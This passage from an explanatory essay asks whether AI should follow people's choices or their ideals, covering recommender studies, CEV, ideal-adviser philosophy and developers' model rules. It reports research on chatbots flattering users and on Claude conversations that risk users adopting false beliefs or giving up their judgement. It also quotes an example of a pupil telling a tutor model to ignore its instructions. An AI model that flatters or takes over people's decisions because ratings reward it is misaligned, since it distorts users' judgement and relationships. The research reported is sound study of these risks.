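| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest tips on personal finance, while the actual one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. An AI trained on clicks would learn to recommend the scandal story. Yet people felt better off after reading the article that matched their ideals, and were willing to pay about 19 per cent more a month for the service that recommended it. Everyone eventually read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so these ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it.

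But the benefits were modest. Even people who received ideal recommendations rated how much better off they felt just below the middle of the scale, on average. The researchers also measured feelings rather than lasting gains, so we don't know whether anyone who read the finance tips later managed money better. People who like to think of themselves as serious readers may say a serious article did them good whether or not it did. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone came back to the service.

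Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter selected to those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than the political tweets in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets Twitter selected were also much angrier than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. A company that looked only at time spent would have thought the ranking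 suited its users, and would have missed that they liked its political selections less.

The researchers then ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted, and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as on Twitter's timeline, and fewer tweets came from the other side. The new selection did not clearly change how users felt about their political opponents.

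Nobody used this timeline, so we can't tell whether people would have stuck with it. It also drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed. In another version, the researchers favoured less hostile tweets whenever a user liked several equally. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without adding more tweets from the user's own side. But the researchers chose this rule themselves, and users hadn't asked for it.

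### Do people prefer chatbots that flatter them?

Chatbots often tell people they have behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a dispute. When the forum had blamed the writer, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

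The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that took their side or one that disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, those whose chatbot took their side were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

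People still preferred the flattery. Across the experiments, they rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the experiment on real conflicts, they rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use the flattering chatbot again for similar questions, although the researchers did not track whether they used it again.

The comparison probably makes flattery look more popular than it is. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Someone who had behaved quite well in a quarrel would have good reason to dislike a chatbot that condemned them. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have been more popular than either version.

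Participants may also have misunderstood what they were getting, since they often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Like Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, they may have wanted an honest opinion and believed they had received one. An AI trained on their ratings would still learn to agree with them.

In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

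### Do people mind when a chatbot weakens their judgement?

In research led by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken people's judgement or their control over their own actions. They used an AI model to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users might come to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements to Claude, or let it make personal decisions that didn't reflect their own values. A single conversation rarely shows what someone values or does next, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm.

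Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in about 8 per cent of them. Some users asked Claude whether their partner was manipulating them and accepted its answer. Others had Claude write their romantic messages and seem to have sent them word for word. A few later regretted it and told Claude, "it wasn't me".

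The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. A chatbot trained directly on these ratings could therefore learn to take over people's decisions.

Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually handed over their moral judgement or acted against their values. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers often identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret what a chatbot led them to do will rate it badly. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the users did not know the beliefs were false.

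The ratings can't show that users preferred to give up their own judgement. Each thumbs up or down applied to a whole conversation, and the same user might have been equally happy with a reply that helped them think the problem through. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 invented prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Picking replies this way made Claude neither much more nor much less likely to take over, whereas relying on the raw ratings might have made it more likely.

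### Why might choices still be the better guide?

Anyone who wants an AI to look past people's choices has to offer better evidence of what they want, and stated ideals have problems too. People can say they would ideally read an article without spending the time to read it, and they may say so to impress a researcher or themselves. In the pension survey that Beshears and colleagues describe, almost none of the employees who planned to save more did so. Khambatta and colleagues told participants that anyone who turned down the recommended article would get a randomly chosen one instead. Of those offered the article that matched their ideals, 60 per cent turned it down for a random one.

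People can also be right to choose what is easy or fun. Readers got more enjoyment from the articles they actually wanted than from the ones they ideally wanted, and enjoyment is a benefit. An accountant who has spent all day on other people's finances may have good reason to prefer the paternity scandal. Someone who has Claude write a complaint to the gas company may lose nothing she cares about. Sharma and colleagues accept that losing a skill is not always harmful, citing people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

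Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against only minimising the time users regret, because a platform could reduce that time to zero by driving everyone away. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so a platform that ignored behaviour would know very little about most of its users.

The error from trusting choices may be small, too. A beta of 0.7 means a stronger bias than the laboratory averages in the last section. With a beta of 0.9, which is about average for tedious work, an AI would conclude that the woman discounts learning by 10 per cent. It would misread only those evenings when she expects a benefit between 10 and about 11.1. If laboratory experiments underestimate present bias, as Reddinger suspects, the error would be larger.

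This defence works best when people know what they are getting and soon find out whether they like it. Someone who picks a dull film will pick a different kind next time. It works less well when people mistake flattery for honest advice or never discover that a belief is false, because their later choices will repeat the mistake. People's choices also depend partly on what an AI has already shown them. For example, Twitter's ranking influences which accounts people follow, so even a chronological list of tweets from those accounts partly reflects its earlier selections.

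### What can better inference fix?

An AI could learn from what people plan as well as from what they do. If it knew that the woman plans to study whenever she expects a benefit of more than 10, but actually studies only when she expects more than 14.3, it could divide 10 by 14.3 to get her beta, 0.7. If she instead simply disliked studying more, she would plan to study only when she expected more than 14.3, too. Researchers have been working on this kind of inference since at least *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015).

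Better inference could also allow for people's mistakes about facts. Suppose she expects a benefit of 8 from each evening of a statistics course, when the real benefit would be 20. She never plans to go, so her plans and her actions agree, but she would probably change her mind if she knew the real benefit. The AI would need evidence about the course as well as about her to discover this. Similarly, an AI that knew people wanted honest advice, and could recognise flattery, would not have to conclude from a high rating that a flattering reply was what they wanted.

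But an AI can't infer which of someone's conflicting preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences should, and no amount of data about the woman's evenings could prove them right. Most people would probably side with her plan to study, but they might hesitate to side with a father's plan to work every weekend if, when Saturday comes, he plays with his children instead.

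An AI also can't infer a wish to improve that someone doesn't have. If the woman is right to expect a benefit of only 8, she has no plan to study and is making no mistake for the AI to correct, so even an AI that understood her perfectly would let her keep watching videos. Present bias probably explains only a tenth to a third of low take-up even among people who want to learn and plan to, so many courses would stay empty even if an AI corrected for it.

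Learning people's ideals more accurately has the same limit. In surveys, people are keener to become calmer, livelier and more productive than to become more honest or fair, so an AI that followed their ideals would give lower priority to helping them become more honest or fair.

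## Would extrapolating people's wishes supply the improvement they do not choose?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for a far more powerful AI, seems to avoid the problem of low take-up. The AI would model wiser versions of people and act on what those versions would want, so nobody would have to enrol in a class or turn on a study mode.

Yudkowsky explains that the AI would estimate the effect of upgrades to a person's mind, such as new knowledge, a year to sit and think, or fifty more years of growing up. It could then estimate what someone would want after taking a statistics course, even if that person would never give up twenty evenings to take it.

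Extrapolation gives the AI a better-informed request, but the real person still knows no statistics. The extrapolated request may not even differ from the original, because it depends partly on what the person wants now.

### What would the AI make of a student who takes the answer?

Suppose three students each ask a chatbot to write a statistics assignment for them. Ana believes, wrongly, that she can pass the exam without practising. Ben knows that he learns nothing by copying and wishes he were the kind of person who works through hard problems, but he gives in when he is tired. Cara's course has no exam, and she wants the mark but has no interest in statistics. The table shows whether each clause of Yudkowsky's formula, taken alone, would lead the AI to conclude that each student really wants help learning.

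| Clause | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Yes | No | No |
| Thought faster | Possibly | No | No |
| Were more the people we wished we were | No | Yes | No |
| Had grown up farther together | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |

The condition *knew more* works for Ana because she already wants to pass. Hearing that an ordinary chatbot lowered the Turkish students' exam scores might be enough to change her request, whether or not she likes statistics. Ben already knows what he loses by copying, and the facts give Cara no reason to care.

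If people *thought faster*, they would mostly be better at getting what they already want. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who thinks for an extra week finds a simpler way to fetch a banana but still wants the banana. Cara might use the extra thought to find a safer way to cheat. Ben's problem is present bias, so he could work out the costs and benefits perfectly and still give tomorrow's benefits too little weight tonight.

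The condition *were more the people we wished we were* helps Ben. He wishes he were more persistent, so the AI models a more persistent Ben, who asks for hints. Cara has no such wish for the AI to build on. Arbital's later version of the formula, which relies on self-knowledge and self-control instead, might help her a little more. In Arbital's example, someone wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this comes from the goodness of their heart, until a printout of their emotions shows how bitter they feel towards people who wear them. If Cara saw that she avoids statistics because she is afraid of failing, she might reconsider, but only if she disliked making decisions out of fear.

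Only the clause *had grown up farther together* could give Cara a wish she lacks altogether. In the model, she might spend years among people who enjoy statistics and come to share their interest. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an infant's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated it in isolation might produce a kind of super-infant instead of an adult. This is one of his reasons for starting from humanity's wishes together.

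But influence can also make people worse. Cara might spend those years among people who copy everything. Yudkowsky suggests that people's extrapolated wishes could exclude some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, but that helps only if people wish to be free of those influences.

### How far can the AI trust the model?

The further the model moves from the real person, the harder it is to know whether the AI has extrapolated correctly. Yudkowsky offers three measures of this, which he calls ad hoc.

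*Distance* is how hard an extrapolated wish would be to explain to the person as they are now, and how uncertain the steps leading to it are. Ana would agree at once that she needs to practise, so her wish for help is close. A prediction that Cara would love statistics after ten years in the right company is much more distant.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. Someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and Cara might have a 30 per cent chance of coming to like statistics. Wishing to be a better person can reduce spread or increase it. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become will also be unpredictable in many other choices.

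*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Ben is muddled in this sense if he resents a chatbot that withholds the answer, but is sorry the next day if it gives him the answer.

When an extrapolation has too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

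He also wants distant wishes to carry more weight as reasons to forbid something than as reasons to require it. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, he thinks this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. A ban rules out only a narrow range of futures, so a mistaken one usually leaves plenty of good options open. That may not be true of a mistaken command, which steers humanity into a narrow range.

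If CEV worked this way, it might stop people from closing every university, or from altering their brains so that they were never curious again. It would need much more agreement and much better predictions to make anyone study. Yudkowsky notes that extrapolating the wish to be better can greatly increase the distance between people's present wishes and their extrapolated ones, so CEV would often have the least power to impose the predicted wishes that depend most on self-improvement.

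Yudkowsky partly changed his mind about these rules before he published the paper. He worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He came to see the rules as features of a pleasant world that people might choose, and left open whether the initial design should include them.

Extrapolating further may also leave people agreeing on less. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after each walks 10 metres, but could be far apart after 100 miles. People's values may look similar today partly because they have reflected so little. Even two people who concluded that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what the future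 should contain.

Yudkowsky expects more agreement than this, because some disputes rest on factual mistakes that more knowledge would remove. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, though, CEV faces a trade-off, because a little extrapolation leaves people much as they are and a lot may leave the AI with few shared wishes to act on.

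### Where would people still have to improve in real life?

Yudkowsky intended CEV to be temporary, a breathing space in which humanity can grow up. He thinks it would switch to direct voting once people are "grown enough to handle it". At first, the AI would give some weight to a person's immediate decision, but could overrule it if their future self would predictably be horrified. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until their votes could settle matters directly.

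He also guesses that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to humanity. CEV would set a few background rules for the world without managing the details of people's lives, so Cara could presumably keep copying her homework. He even thinks the AI would harm people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies.

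People would therefore have to grow up on their own. If they treated the breathing space as most of the Californian students treated free tutoring, the handover might never come. But the Californian trial lasted one term, and the students were busy teenagers. People with centuries to spare and no need to earn a living might behave differently.

Oddly, people with low ideals could also meet the test for the handover sooner than people with high ones. Yudkowsky would delay direct votes because people's decisions don't match their volitions. This gap can close as people's decisions improve, but it can also be small from the start because they have no wish to be different. Once someone like Cara had the relevant facts, her decisions might match her volition quite well, while Ben's would still fall short of his. Yudkowsky also says that voters should be wise enough, but the AI has to begin with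 people's own idea of wisdom.

Real growth would matter even more if most people had no wish to be kinder or fairer, because improving them in the model could make them better informed without making them less selfish. Yudkowsky suggests that programmers who refused to run such a CEV could start again from an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three attempts. This would supply the missing improvement, but only by replacing real people's wishes with those of people the programmers had imagined.

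### Does an idealised self have any authority?

Philosophers debated extrapolated wishes long before anyone proposed that an AI should act on them. According to *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for a person is what an idealised version of that person would want for them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses Peter Railton's well-known version, in which a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without mistakes.

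This account explains how people can be wrong about their own good, as Fred is about the boxes, even though their good depends on their own desires. The phrase "want themselves to want" makes clear that Railton is asking what a better-informed person would want for her less-informed self, in that self's situation, which is often confused with what she would want for herself now. An expert statistician has no use for a beginners' course, but she might want her younger self to take one.

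The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a person would have reason to follow such an adviser. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's argument in a review. Someone who bluntly points out their friends' faults may not know how much this hurts. To be fully informed, their adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort, which takes empathy the person lacks. But the person may then have no reason to care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the pie that a chocolate-loving version of themselves would choose. Cara could likewise say that she has no reason to care what a statistics-loving version of herself wants.

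Rosati also argues that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes no sense. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others requires a different character than fully appreciating a life of cheerful insensitivity. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they had no character of their own from which to prefer either. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable.

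Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply only to theories that require complete information. A theory based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing might avoid these objections. Yudkowsky's short-distance wishes roughly fit this description, since Ana only needs to learn one fact about the exam.

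Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting people's personal ideals among their motives. On this view, Ben has a reason to listen to a more studious version of himself because he already wants to be studious. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Rosati writes that everyone has an ideal of the person they want to be, and that people sometimes deliberately try to develop themselves. But people's ideals differ, and Cara's may be to become calmer or a better friend, which gives her no reason to listen to an adviser who loves statistics.

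Some of these objections may matter less for CEV. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that ideal-adviser theories define a person's good, whereas CEV is only meant to approximate it. An approximation can be useful even if no perfect adviser could exist. The article itself suggests simulating several versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and letting them vote and trade. No single version would then have to appreciate every kind of life, but someone would still have to decide which versions to include and how the voting should work.

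In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that only a further choice can settle such decisions. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines for a purpose that the real Carlsmith cannot understand. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, which his idealised self says would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or has just turned into an alien.

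The same problem arises with smaller changes. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether reading it would give them insight or be a kind of brainwashing, knowing that afterward they will call it insight. The order of experiences may matter too. The AI's model of Cara might become a devoted statistician if it met a good statistics teacher first, or an equally devoted pianist if it met a piano teacher first.

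Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing how to idealise someone, and finds problems with each:

- The AI could use a method that doesn't depend on what the person thinks, such as giving them all the facts. But facts alone don't tell people how to settle conflicts between their desires.
- It could use the method the person favours now. But people may favour no single method, or may favour a bad one that locks in their present mistakes.
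- It could use the method that the idealised person would favour. But this is circular, and almost any method can pass the test. Someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

He also asks why a desire about one's desires should take priority over other desires. A woman might want her colleague to suffer and wish she didn't. Most people would side with her wish, but Carlsmith points out that both are just desires. The same is true of Ben's wish to be studious and his wish for a free evening. CEV's clause about the people we wish we were favours his wish to be studious, and Carlsmith argues that favouring it needs a defence.

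Carlsmith still sees a use for idealised selves. Most plausible versions of a person will agree on some things, such as not devoting their life to eating bricks. But he thinks people should treat these versions as advisers and decide for themselves which ones to follow. When a friend worried that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject it. This view is a bigger problem for CEV than for an AI that only advises, because CEV would act on the idealised wishes without waiting for people to accept them.

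Evidence on take-up can't resolve this dispute, because even if every evening class were full, that would not show whether an idealised self has authority over the people attending. It bears only on the narrower question of whether people would care what their idealised selves wanted, which Norlin rightly calls empirical.

### Is there a true preference beneath the mistakes?

Much of the research on present bias assumes that people have real preferences hidden by their mistakes. Economists call the attempt to recover these preferences *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no reason to believe that such a chooser exists.

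Suppose that a student enrols in whichever of two courses the university's website lists first. The student may have no preference between them beyond what the order of the list creates. In that case, an economist who treated the order's effect as a mistake could correct all the student's errors of fact and logic and still find no underlying preference. Similarly, Ben wants hints on Sunday and the answer on Thursday, and there may be no further fact about which he really prefers.

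*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that preference purification needs only a standard that others can apply from outside to judge whether a person's preferences fit together, not a rational chooser inside the person. This removes the odd psychology, but there may be several ways to make someone's preferences fit together. Ben would be equally consistent whether he always wanted hints or stopped wishing to be studious.

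CEV depends less on a hidden chooser than the criticism might suggest. Yudkowsky says nobody has a display in the back of their neck showing their volition, so the AI has to construct that volition by a method someone must define. If the method gives no clear result, he counts this as spread or muddle. Arbital gives the example of people who prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI can still help them by letting them choose their own topping and making sure nobody has poisoned the pizza. But if the method gives no clear result for Ben, the AI may have no answer to whether he should study.

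Take-up figures don't settle this question either, because both sides can explain them. Far more workers saved for a pension when their employer enrolled them automatically. Infante and colleagues would expect this if preferences depend on how the options are presented. Economists who believe in true preferences would expect it too, because they regard ignoring a form as a mistake. The smokers' repeated attempts to quit are better evidence that some wishes persist across situations.

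### Do most people want to correct their values?

The computer engineer Wei Dai thinks many AI researchers assume that people suspect they are confused about what is right and are eager to find out by reasoning, which he thinks is true of only a few people, mainly moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. Dai suggests that most people instead treat morality as a game in which they win status by displaying virtue. If such people asked an AI to make them more moral, they might partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe.

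Dai bases this on history, personal observation and a book by the journalist Will Storr, which reports that only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations were anonymous. That figure is weak evidence, because many donors give to relatives or friends, who know who they are. People can also care about both status and being right. One reply to Dai was that philosophers also compete for status, in a group that awards it for careful reasoning.

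Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting to do particular good things, such as helping the poor, from wanting to do whatever is best and being willing to change course when one learns what that is. They similarly suspect that most people would find the idea of open-ended moral reflection confused, assume that such reflection wouldn't change their views, or see the person it turned them into as undesirably alien.

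They give the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. You might suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince you that your partner's interests deserve no special importance, and that you would then spend the money differently. Few people would change what they buy because of this. Some might agree to reflect only within limits, like politicians who choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out.

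CEV doesn't ask people to take their idealised selves' advice, but it may still need their consent to being improved. It would look for that consent in their minds instead of asking for it. Yudkowsky's formula requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way those people want them extrapolated. If most people don't want the AI to reason them out of their present values, this clause could let them refuse. Ignoring the refusal would mean relying on an idealised self to say how it should be idealised, which is the circular reasoning that Carlsmith describes.

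The evidence on self-improvement gives these doubts some support. People in surveys were less keen to improve their judgement than most of their other strengths, and less keen to become fairer or more honest than to become calmer or livelier. Many were also reluctant to take a pill to improve traits like empathy because they feared becoming someone else, a fear close to Moorhouse and MacAskill's idea of an alien self. However, a well-chosen slogan was enough to overcome that reluctance.

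Low take-up of education supports the doubts much less. Someone can skip a statistics course and still want to know whether it is wrong to eat meat. The courses also took time and effort, whereas reflection in a model would require neither from the person. Low take-up shows that many wishes to learn are too weak to get people to take a course, but CEV could still count those wishes.

The commenter who told Dai that philosophers play the status game too also argued that people's values are largely genetic and fixed, and that reasoning and status-seeking affect only the values people pretend to have. The commenter admitted to having only loose arguments for this. If this is true, an AI could look for people's actual values without needing them to reflect. For CEV, fixed values would be easier to predict but would leave the AI less to improve, and if people only pretend to want to be kinder,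 the AI would have no such wish to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky replies to pessimists that they are using a standard when they judge other people to be rotten. If someone pictures a selfish future and says "Yuck", the AI would extrapolate that judgement along with everything else in their mind. Even a rotten person gives the AI something to work from if they can picture something nicer.

This answer is partly right. It explains why CEV might give weight to the belief of many students that using AI for homework harms their critical thinking, even though they use it anyway and a choice-based AI would count only that use. But it shows only that the person saying "Yuck" has the right standard, not that other people do, which was the worry. People can also dislike an outcome without disliking it enough to give anything up. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away only about 6 per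 cent of what their wealth could earn in a year, although they could give far more without much change in how they live.

Mild wishes could still be enough where nobody opposes them. Surveys find that people on average want to be at least a little more honest and kind, and presumably few want to be less so. Under Yudkowsky's rules, wishes that agree add up, so CEV might support kindness when it requires little sacrifice. When kindness conflicts with something people want more, such as keeping their wealth, the AI would have to rely on a prediction that they would come to care more about kindness than they do now. Such predictions are the furthest from people's present wishes, and people are most likely to disown them.

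## May an AI push people to improve when they do not choose to?

Ana, Ben and Cara, the students from the last section, have each asked a chatbot to write a statistics assignment. Ana thinks she can pass the exam without practising, Ben wishes he were more persistent, and Cara only wants the mark. The chatbot can't make them study, but its developer can decide how hard it pushes them to.

### How hard could a chatbot push?

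The chatbot could write the assignment. This gives each student what they want when they ask, and it fully satisfies Cara. But Ana will still believe she doesn't need to practise, and Ben will regret it the next day.

It could instead ask what kind of help the student wants. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announces a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, shows the chatbot asking a teenager how they want to approach an algebra problem. The question helps people who would like hints but didn't think to ask for them. It helps Ben less, because he has to answer that same evening, while he is tired, and it doesn't help Ana unless it comes with a warning about the exam. People also stop reading questions that come too often. OpenAI warns in its *Model Spec* (2025), the rules it writes for its models' behaviour, that asking users to confirm every trivial action could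 get them into the habit of confirming everything.

Ben might do better if he could decide on Sunday how the chatbot should treat him on Thursday. ChatGPT for Teens has a setting for this called Study Hours, which lets teenagers choose times when the tutoring mode is on by default. The setting follows what Ben wants when he plans, but like other commitment devices, it helps only people who expect to be tempted. Ana sees no need for it, and Cara doesn't want it. Parents can also set Study Hours, and then the setting follows what the parent wants, whether or not the child agrees.

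A stronger push is to make tutoring the default, so that students get hints unless they ask again for the answer. ChatGPT for Teens comes close to this by redirecting teenagers to the tutoring mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. OpenAI does not say whether a teenager who insists can still get the answer.

This kind of default serves what the designer thinks most students would want on reflection, so it fails when the designer is wrong about a particular student. For example, a father checking his daughter's homework would have to explain himself before he could see the solution. Opting out can also take some effort. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), people whom the system mistakes for teenagers can opt out by verifying their age. And some defaults are too weak to matter. When Khanmigo's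 chat window began to open by itself, pupils sent no more messages than before.

Finally, the chatbot could withhold the answer altogether. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to act as an algebra tutor and never give the full solution. When a pupil tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve a problem, OpenAI wants it to keep giving hints. The model is following the developer's instructions, so it doesn't have to judge what is good for the pupil.

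Withholding an answer fails when the pupil can get it somewhere else. *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026) quotes Laura Yeager, a school principal in Oklahoma, who expects teenagers who want shortcuts to keep finding them. OpenAI relies on users' freedom to go elsewhere to protect them. It lets developers restrict what their products will do, partly because it expects overly restrictive products to lose customers. Competition therefore protects Cara from an overbearing tutor, but it also lets Ben escape a tutor he had wanted.

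### What do developers tell their models to do?

OpenAI wants its models to consider users' long-term goals but never to pursue goals that users' instructions don't state or imply. A model may politely push back if it infers that a request "runs counter to the user's best interests", but it must respect the user's final decision. It must not enforce morality. OpenAI says models should normally stay neutral on moral questions because the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

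One of OpenAI's rules contains a version of the premise that people want to improve themselves. Without evidence to the contrary, a model should assume that users have a "weak preference towards self-actualization", as well as towards kindness and truth. "Weak" fits the evidence quite well, since most people say they would like to be better in many ways but do little about it. The assumption helps a model interpret unclear requests but can't override instructions. For example, it might lead ChatGPT to explain its working when a user types "help with question 3", but not "just the answer".

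These rules date from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, updates in December 2025 and August 2026 added guidance on teenagers, among other changes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest.

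Both companies would probably let the chatbot give Cara the answer, unless they objected to cheating. If Ben has told the chatbot that he wants to work through hard problems, both would let it remind him. Neither company's document clearly permits a model to withhold the answer from an adult solely because studying would be good for them.

### How could a model tell what someone would endorse?

If all three students type the same sentence, the model needs other evidence to tell them apart. Ben may have told it in September that he wanted to get good at statistics, and Ana may have mentioned her exam earlier in the conversation. A university that provides the chatbot can tell it which assignments count towards a mark. A request at midnight is a weaker clue, because the student may be giving in to temptation or already know the material.

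A model could first consider whether the task involves a skill the person might want to learn. A nurse who asks for a tidier rota is probably not trying to learn how to format rotas. If the task might involve such a skill, the model could look for anything the person has said about wanting to learn it, and rely on that over a guess based on what similar people want. If it found nothing, it could weigh how bad a wrong guess would be against the nuisance of asking, as OpenAI recommends for unclear requests.

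A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the push matters. Suppose 100 students ask for a finished answer, but 30 of them would on reflection have preferred hints, which are worth 10 points more to each of them than the answer. If a one-line offer of hints annoys every student by 0.5 points, the total annoyance is 50 points, so the offer is worthwhile if more than 5 students accept it. If the chatbot withholds the answer and the other 70 students each lose 10 points, the total loss is 700 points, while the gain is at most 300. In this example, a light push makes sense even if few students would prefer hints, but withholding the answer makes sense only if most would.

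The phrase "on reflection" leaves open when the reflection happens. Ben might endorse hints on Sunday, and again after a bad exam. If he copies the answer and passes anyway, he might look back and be glad of the free evening. A developer could learn more by asking students a few weeks later whether they had received the right kind of help.

### Can an AI encourage reflection without taking sides?

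In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, MacAskill describes a range of possible AIs. One extreme is a tool that obeys completely, like a hammer, which works equally well on a nail or on someone's head. The other is an AI with its own goals, which helps people only when doing so serves those goals. Existing chatbots fall between the two, since they refuse to help anyone design smallpox and may push back when someone wants to hide an affair.

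MacAskill would like AI to go further than this, but not so far that it promotes a particular moral view. When someone asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, a completely obedient AI might work out what the person most wants at that moment. He would prefer one that helps them reflect on their values, without telling them that, for example, Kant's moral philosophy is true. He thinks an AI could often nudge people in ways that are better for them by their own standards, even if that doesn't perfectly match their instructions.

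With Cara, such an AI might ask what she hopes to do after her degree and, if that work involves statistics, mention it. It wouldn't tell her that an educated life is better than a comfortable one. But encouraging reflection is not completely neutral, because it favours people who like to examine their values over those who would rather not. The AI's choice of questions can also influence the outcome. If it asks Cara about her career, she may think about statistics, while a question about her friends might lead her to close the laptop and go out.

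The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that many people find the idea creepy. They might accept nudges from an AI whose values they share, but if an AI's developers held very different views, they would wonder how it was slanting its answers to steer them.

Wiblin also raises the argument that an AI that only follows instructions is safer because it has no vision of a good life and so has less reason to seek power. MacAskill adds that any attempt by such an AI to manipulate people is a clear sign that something has gone wrong, whereas developers who have trained an AI to nudge people for their own good may find it harder to tell whether they intended a particular nudge.

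MacAskill takes this argument seriously but isn't sure it works. An AI learns from text by and about people with goals, so one that begins without goals may pick up bad ones. Training an AI to obey any order might also teach it to behave like the kind of person who would obey any order. He thinks only experiments can settle which approach is safer.

### Why leave people alone?

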